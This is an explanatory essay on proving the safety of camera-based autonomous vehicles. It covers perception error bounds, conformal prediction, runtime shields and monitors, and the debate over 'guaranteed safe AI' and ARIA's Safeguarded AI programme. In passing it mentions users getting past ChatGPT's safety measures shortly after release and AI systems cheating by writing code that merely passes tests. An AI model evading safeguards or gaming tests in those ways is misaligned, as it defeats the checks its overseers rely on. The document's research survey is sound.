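An existing tool, DeepG, bounds each pixel from above and below by linear functions of the angles and shifts. Linear bound propagation then carries these bounds through the pasting, the controller and the laws of motion. This preserves some of the connection between pixels that interval bounds lose, such as the fact that when the arm is at 40 degrees, all its pixels must match an image of the arm at that angle.

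Estornell and colleagues tested controllers that take colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, which have 30,000 values. The time to bound the images for one step grew more slowly than the number of pixels:

| System | 25 × 25 pixels | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.36 s | 1.13 s | 4.32 s |
| CartPole | 4.83 s | 5.96 s | 17.28 s |
| Acrobot | 4.92 s | 6.03 s | 26.20 s |

The bounds were useful for several steps but became looser with each one, especially for the angle of Acrobot's lower arm. They also tended to be looser for larger images. The researchers trained a separate controller for each image size, so this may be because the controllers for large images behave less predictably, rather than because of image size itself. The researchers did not split the set of initial states into smaller pieces, though doing so would probably have tightened the bounds.

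Unlike a learned generator, geometry gives proved bounds on the images. Estornell and colleagues point out that methods with a learned generator may miss images that the real system would produce. But geometry only helps if the scene consists of known objects that move in known ways. Rotating a flat picture of an arm can reproduce the arm's motion in a two-dimensional simulation. When a pedestrian turns around, however, the camera sees a different side of them, which no rotation of the earlier picture can show.

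### Bounding the network's error

Other researchers leave the images out of the proof. Their systems have a perception network that estimates the state and a separate controller that acts on the estimate, like the taxiing system. If g(s) is the true value of the quantity that the network estimates, its output is

$$y = g(s) + v$$

where v is the error. The verifier only needs a bound on v, whatever the size of the image or the network. Hsieh and colleagues proposed such simplified models of perception in 2022 under the name "approximate abstractions", and Astorga and colleagues developed methods for constructing perception contracts in 2023. As Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, a perception contract bounds the network's error tightly enough to prove that the whole system is safe.

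The invented aircraft shows how one can derive a contract from the requirement. Suppose it must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. It now steers by half its estimated offset, so an offset of s becomes

$$s - \tfrac{1}{2}(s + v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - v)$$

This stays within 1.5 metres exactly when s and v differ by at most 3. When the aircraft is on the centreline, the network's estimate may be wrong by up to 3 metres in either direction. When the aircraft is 1.5 metres to the right, the network may place it up to 4.5 metres too far right but only 1.5 metres too far left, because an estimate left of the centreline would make the aircraft steer further right. If every estimate stays within these limits, the aircraft never leaves the permitted strip, however long it taxis.

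This gives the network a specification that follows from the requirement on the whole vehicle, which Seshia and colleagues lacked in 2018. But proving that the network satisfies it would still require a description of the possible images, so researchers usually estimate the error from a sample instead.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose engineers run a perception network on 99 labelled images that it has not trained on and sort the errors by size. They want a bound that the next error exceeds at most 5 percent of the time. The rule for N errors and a miss rate of α is to take the error in position

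$$\big\lceil (N + 1)(1 - \alpha) \big\rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 99 and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error.

This holds because the new error is one of 100, and if nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it does not exceed the bound. The argument requires no assumptions about how the errors are distributed or how the network works. But the 95 percent is an average over possible samples. For a particular sample of 99 errors, the share of future errors within the bound could easily be 92 or 98 percent.

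The condition that nothing distinguishes the new error from the other 99 is called exchangeability, and it means that the 100 errors are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy it. If the 99 images come from the afternoon and the new one from early morning, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

A closed loop violates the condition even when the light stays the same. Successive images are similar, so one large error often follows another. An error also changes the steering, which changes where the camera takes the next image. One remedy is to bound each step separately and divide the permitted miss rate among the steps. For a run of 90 steps and a total miss rate of 5 percent, each step gets 0.056 percent. This requires at least 1,799 calibration runs, and with exactly that many, the bound for each step is the largest error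 at that step in any of the runs.

A better remedy is to treat a whole run as one observation. Engineers record the largest error in each of 99 runs and take the 95th smallest. Runs that start from independently chosen states are exchangeable, even if the errors within each run are strongly dependent. The calibration runs must use the same controller as the finished system, because a different controller would take the vehicle to different places.

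### Bounds that depend on the state

A single error bound for the whole run has to cover the part of the route where the errors are largest. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into regions and computes a separate bound for each. For region i, the method records the largest error in each run and applies the conformal rule with a miss rate αᵢ. The miss rates add up to a chosen total, for example 5 percent, so the chance that any bound fails during a run is at most that total. An existing tool, Verisig, then computes the reachable sets, using the bound for the region the vehicle is in.

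They tested this on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from 400-by-600-pixel images that the researchers blurred. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. In the comparison method, the bounds vary with time instead of position. The table gives the total width of the reachable sets over 90 steps at each method's best setting.

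| Method | Total width | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds that vary with time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| 2 regions | 9.496 | 95.2% | 96 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.254 | 95.2% | 111 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |

More regions give tighter reachable sets but take longer, because a set that crosses a boundary between regions splits into cases. In a second experiment, a model racing car located itself with a laser scanner instead of a camera. The reachable sets were hardly smaller than with time-based bounds (2.456 against 2.469 square metres), but the verified distance to the wall rose from at most 20 centimetres to 21 centimetres.

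Geng, Waite and colleagues present the blur as a test under changed conditions because the network was trained on images without it. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that the method can measure a network's errors in conditions unlike its training, but it did not test whether the bounds still hold when conditions change after calibration.

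### Measured error rates

An error bound treats every permitted error as possible at every step. This is too pessimistic for many networks, which make large errors only rarely. In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues instead built a model of the taxiing system from the network's measured error rates. Engineers divide the possible positions into a few classes and run the network on labelled images from each. The results form a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network assigns each class to images from each true class. A program called a probabilistic model checker then uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

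Suppose the network missed an aircraft's leftward drift in 10 of 100 labelled images, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway if the network misses the drift twice in a row. The model puts the chance of leaving the taxiway at 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. This calculation assumes that the two misses are independent once we know the aircraft's position. If a shadow causes the first miss and stays in view, a second miss is almost certain, and the chance of leaving the taxiway is close to 10 percent. A confusion matrix compiled from separate images doesn't measure how often one miss follows another.

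*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines a model of this kind with a shield, a program that blocks dangerous commands while the system is running. The perception network outputs a set of possible positions instead of a single one, and conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability. The shield permits a command only if, for every position in the set, the chance of failing within five steps is at most λ, assuming the best possible commands afterwards.

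For a system that always knows its position, starts safely and always has a permitted command, they prove that the chance of failing within n steps is at most

$$1 - (1 - \lambda)^n$$

This limit is weak for long runs. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in the paper's experiments, it is 96 percent after 30 steps. The paper has no corresponding theorem for a system that relies on a perception network.

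They tested the shield with a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway. The network sorted images into 15 classes, each combining one of five distances from the centreline with one of three headings. When the sets contained the true position with 95 percent probability, the robot generally failed less often than with a shield that trusted the network's single best guess. At 99 or 99.5 percent, it failed even less often, but the sets became so large that the shield frequently blocked every command and left the robot stuck. It therefore completed fewer runs than without the sets.

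The conformal guarantee does not strictly apply to these runs. The researchers calibrated the network on images from random positions on the taxiway, but under the shield, the permitted commands determine which positions the robot visits. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating, and repeating. They leave open whether this would establish the guarantee, because each recalibration changes the shield's behaviour again.

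### Checking the model in a new place

A confusion matrix is also uncertain because it is estimated from a limited number of images. Scarbro and colleagues kept 15 percent of their 5,500 images for testing, an average of 55 for each of the 15 classes. An error that occurs in 1 percent of images is more likely than not to be absent from a sample of 55, in which case the model would assign it zero probability.

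Peper and colleagues therefore replace each measured frequency with a confidence interval. For 10 misses in 100 images, a 95 percent interval runs from 4.9 to 17.6 percent. The model checker uses the worst values within the intervals, so the calculated chance of two misses in a row rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data behind the model, the system meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β.

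Engineers then check whether the same model still applies in a new environment. They collect new runs there, use Bayes' rule to estimate which error rates are plausible, and calculate the probability that the new rates lie inside the old intervals. Suppose the network misses the drift in 12 of 100 new images. If all miss rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the new rate lies inside the old interval of 4.9 to 17.6 percent is about 92 percent. With 30 misses in 100 images, that probability falls below 1 percent, and engineers can no longer rely on the old proof in the new environment.

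A real system has many positions, each with its own error rates, and there is no obvious way to combine the results. Peper and colleagues recommend the median over all positions, because positions with little data can give misleadingly low values. They report that it reliably separates familiar environments from changed ones in a synthetic example and in Mountain Car. But a median can hide a local failure. If the network fails only where a second runway crosses the first, most positions still match the old model, and the median hardly changes.

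They also describe a more cautious choice, the lowest value for any position. Even this can be too high, because the proof requires the error rate at every position to be inside its interval at the same time. If each of 100 positions independently has a 99 percent chance of this, the chance that all 100 error rates are inside their intervals is only 37 percent.

### How well the models match a camera

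These five studies from 2025 tested their methods in simulation, and none of the image experiments used a physical camera on a moving vehicle. The "real" images in their checks came from the simulator. For the braking car, Geng, Li and colleagues used the recorded image that most closely matched the car's current distance at each step of the reference run, rather than rendering a new one.

A small mismatch between model and camera need not matter. Suppose the invented aircraft's real steering differs from the model's by at most δ metres at every step. The aircraft halves any deviation at each step, so its real path never differs from the modelled path by more than

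$$\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta + \tfrac{1}{4}\delta + \dots = 2\delta$$

A proof with a safety margin of 2δ would also hold for the real aircraft. In an unstable system that multiplies each deviation by 1.5, the same mismatch could grow to more than 6,000δ after 20 steps.

Either calculation needs a limit on the largest mismatch. Geng, Li and colleagues report only averages, such as a difference of 2.5 percent of full braking power between the commands for generated and recorded images. An average can be small even if the commands differ completely at one distance. The researchers suggest that future work could statistically bound the difference between modelled and real runs. Conformal prediction could do this, but the proof would then be probabilistic. Estornell and colleagues likewise say that their method would need a further guarantee before it could apply outside simulation.

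New conditions are a problem for all these methods. The original taxiing network failed in the early morning. A generator trained on afternoon images would never produce a morning image, so a proof based on it would still hold for the model even if the real aircraft left the runway. A conformal bound calibrated in the afternoon would be too small for the morning, and an afternoon confusion matrix would contain the wrong frequencies. The check by Peper and colleagues could reveal the change, but only after someone had collected labelled runs in the early morning. For conditions nobody thought to sample, engineers would have to monitor the assumptions while the system is running.

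## 2023 to 2026: The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Every proof about a vehicle with a camera relies on a model of the world that somebody built. Some researchers expect such models to become good enough to guarantee that even very powerful AI systems are safe. Others doubt that anyone will soon build a good enough model of something as complicated as a street.

### The case for guarantees

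In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building provably safe systems from the hardware up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) summarises the plan. Engineers would start with simple parts such as sensors, memory chips and processors, and use physics to prove that each one meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine the parts into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. Early products might include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

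Dalrymple and colleagues place this plan in a wider family of approaches that they call guaranteed safe AI. The 17 authors include Seshia, Wing, Clark Barrett (who helped develop Reluplex) and Christian Szegedy (who helped discover adversarial examples). They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

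A guaranteed safe system comes with a proof, or at least an upper bound on the probability of harm. Producing one takes a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The first two are the environment model E and the specification Φ under other names. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | Lowest level | Highest level | Barrier for perception |
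|---|---|---|---|
| World model (E) | 0: assumptions are only implicit in the training data | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody has a formula for the images a camera can record |
| Safety specification (Φ) | 0: none | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts | Nobody can define a pedestrian exactly |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check | The network is very large |

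The learned image generators in the taxiing proofs would be Level 1 world models, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as trained black-box simulators. Using a second network to define a stop sign would give a Level 4 specification. A sound verifier such as α,β-CROWN would reach Level 9. A proof can therefore combine an excellent verifier with a poor world model, in which case it provides little evidence about the real vehicle.

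The framework does relax one requirement by letting the verifier check what an AI system produces instead of the system itself. If a network proposes a route through a warehouse and a proof that the route avoids every wall on the map, a small program can check the proof, regardless of the network's size. This doesn't work for a pedestrian detector, because checking its answer is as hard as finding it. For cars, Dalrymple and colleagues adopt Seshia's proposal to specify the whole system.

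### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to this objection that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so a 99 percent guarantee for the hour requires a per-step error probability ε below about 3 in 10 million. Establishing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 11 million independent steps without an error, or about 300 hours of driving. However, successive images are far from independent, and the result would cover only the conditions in which the car drove.

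They also argue that accurate models must be possible, because an AI system has to predict the world well to carry out plans that endanger humanity. But a system can predict well without containing a model that a verifier can use. For example, perception networks recognise most pedestrians, but nobody has extracted a definition of a pedestrian from one.

Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

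People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. This over-approximates human behaviour, which carries the risk of false alarms that Seshia and colleagues identified in such models of traffic. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the 2024 paper, asks how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. For a car, the set might be manageable if it only limits how fast pedestrians can move, but it would still have to be small enough to let the car drive past people on the pavement.

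### The case against

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk. He adds that engineers who model bridges get estimates of failure rates and don't call them guarantees.

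Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the models. He says that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the starting conditions. A street is much simpler than a body, but a proof about a car would also need this data. The perception network's job is to find out what is in the street, so a proof that starts from a complete description of the street assumes what the network is supposed to provide.

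He also objects that a customer cannot easily tell whether a proof applies to the machine in front of them. The machine's wiring might differ from the design, or it might contain a hidden flaw. If it uses a camera, a scratched lens might be enough to make the proof inapplicable.

Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality, and he would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly. He also calls the weights of networks with a few billion parameters completely intractable to reason about. This is fair for networks that weren't designed to be verifiable, but it is too strong as a general claim, since researchers have proved robustness for networks of around a billion parameters that were designed for that purpose.

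Defenders reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than they make. Martinez Suñe points out that a safety specification can include probabilities, so the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. A reader of Dickson's post objects that a DNA synthesiser only needs a proof that it cannot make certain known pathogens, which does not require simulating a body.

In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they do not have to verify arbitrary ones. He adds that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life. Another commenter answers that engineers rarely derive their models from these laws. They fit separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids to measurements. Knowing the laws of light also does not give anyone a usable formula for camera images.

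Omohundro then describes his own aim as protecting infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and computer hardware, against attacks by AI. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, because the designer of a lock or a firewall can decide what it will respond to, much as the makers of an operating system fix the calls that a device driver receives. "Design it to be verifiable" can also apply to a car's neural network and controller, but not to what appears in front of its camera, which the designer cannot control without redesigning the street.

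Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of checking one's own meaning are NP-complete. As with ReLU networks, this is a worst-case result and does not show that typical cases are hard.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme based on the hopeful view. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees. In April 2025, nine teams received funding to develop methods for such guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

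That November, ARIA cancelled a separate strand that would have developed specialised AI systems for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, reports in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for the strand went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

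ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight new projects that share £22 million and work on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, further teams can apply for £2.5 to £3.5 million each by 31 October 2026. The programme ends in late 2027.

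ARIA says it made this change because AI has made cyberattacks a more urgent danger and because results come faster in software. A sceptic could instead read the change as an admission that the physical world is too hard. The existing physical projects will run to their planned end, and Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. But the programme will now provide much less evidence about proofs for physical systems than ARIA first intended.

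### What AI provers can change

In his comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro said that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which he thought would make many safety applications possible. Such a prover doesn't have to be trustworthy, because it writes its proof in a formal language and a small program called a kernel checks every step. Dalrymple says in ARIA's 2025 interview that requiring a proof makes it much harder for an AI system to cheat than requiring only code that passes tests, since the proof must cover every case.

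Stronger provers bear most directly on the size of the network and the length of the run. Ammann's thesis proposes neural certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system moves. Take the invented aircraft that halves its offset s from the centreline at every step. A suitable function is V(s) = s², because

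$$V\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,V(s) \le V(s)$$

This line proves that the aircraft never moves further away, however long it taxis. The simple verifier that tracked ranges could not prove this for even one step. For a system with a neural controller, nobody can guess V by hand, but a computer can train a second network to serve as V. Checking that network still requires a model of the motion and, if the controller uses a camera, a model of the images.

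However, no prover can prove a false claim. For one of the best verifiable CIFAR-10 networks, current tools already settle almost every test image, so a perfect prover could settle only a few more.

On the other two barriers, Dickson and Ammann largely agree about provers. Dickson writes that AI will probably help with proving, but that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann expects that as proof search improves, what people have to take on trust will mostly be the specifications and assumptions, so her programme is developing ways for people to inspect them.

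In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted a program from a network trained to add numbers. A proof in the verification language Dafny then showed that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. The proof also depends on addition having an exact definition, and there is no such definition for recognising a pedestrian.

AI systems may still help to write models and specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as programs, and the pipeline that turns crash reports into Scenic scenes is a small step in that direction. They say the main difficulty is making such models accurate. They also suggest using AI to find cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. For example, one might require the car to detect any pedestrian who is at least 20 percent visible, while the other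 sets the threshold at 30 percent. An AI system could generate street scenes with pedestrians who are between 20 and 30 percent visible, but people would have to decide which rule they want.

### Checking assumptions on the road

Seshia and colleagues take a middle position. They would prove that a system is safe under stated assumptions, then check those assumptions while it runs. In what they call introspective environment modelling, an algorithm examines the system S and searches for an assumption A such that

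$$\text{for every environment } E: \quad E \models A \;\Rightarrow\; E, S \models \Phi$$

A should be as weak as possible, so that it holds in the most situations, and the system's sensors must be able to check it.

The invented aircraft shows why the second condition matters. It stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline if its network's estimate is never wrong by more than 1.5 metres. The aircraft cannot check this error directly because it does not know its true position. Suppose it also has a satellite receiver that is accurate to 0.5 metres. If the two estimates differ by at most 1 metre, the network's error is at most 1.5 metres. The aircraft can check that difference continuously, so a network that failed in the early morning would set off the alarm even if no engineer had thought to test it then. The proof now relies on the receiver's accuracy, which is easier to establish than a perception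 network's.

In the Simplex design, a monitor responds to an alarm by switching from a complicated main controller to a simple fallback that engineers have verified. SOTER, a programming framework for robots that Ankush Desai, Seshia and colleagues presented in 2019, builds systems from units that combine these three parts, and returns control to the main controller once the robot is well away from danger.

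The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a car must stay 5 metres from a stationary obstacle, brakes at 8 metres per second squared and accelerates at up to 3. It is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. Before the next check, the car could cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second. The distance it needs is therefore

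$$5 + 2.0 + \frac{20.3^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 32.8 \text{ metres}$$

If the monitor switches to full braking whenever the obstacle is closer than this, the car stops in time no matter what the network does. But the monitor has to measure the distance without the network. In the simulation by Dreossi and colleagues, the radar had a range of only 30 metres, which would be enough for speeds up to about 68 km/h. At higher speeds, the car would depend on the camera again. On ice, where the car might decelerate at only 2 metres per second squared, the limit would fall to roughly half that speed, so the monitor would also need information about the road surface.

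Some systems have no simple fallback. An aircraft can stop while taxiing but not in flight, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. A strict monitor, like the shield that often left the taxiing robot stuck, can also make a system useless. And a monitor only checks assumptions that a person or algorithm has identified. Seshia and colleagues said in 2022 that extracting assumptions automatically had worked only in simple cases.

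Supporters of guaranteed safe AI use the same design. In the driving example by Dalrymple and colleagues, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions hold, and a backup system satisfies a smaller specification under weaker assumptions. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but when a proof depends on assumptions, something has to check them.

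### What evidence authorities accept

The National Academies, which advise the US government but do not certify products, set out a research agenda for learned components in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The report includes an example of good results in one environment being weak evidence about another. Drones controlled by a neural network beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the drones.

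Under 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, applicants have to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, test the trained network on separate data and provide a way to detect inputs outside those conditions during operation. They do not have to prove that a perception network always gives the right answer. The guidance covers only networks whose parameters stay fixed after approval. Formal methods can contribute evidence that a network is stable under small changes to its input, but the case for the network as a whole still depends heavily on data.
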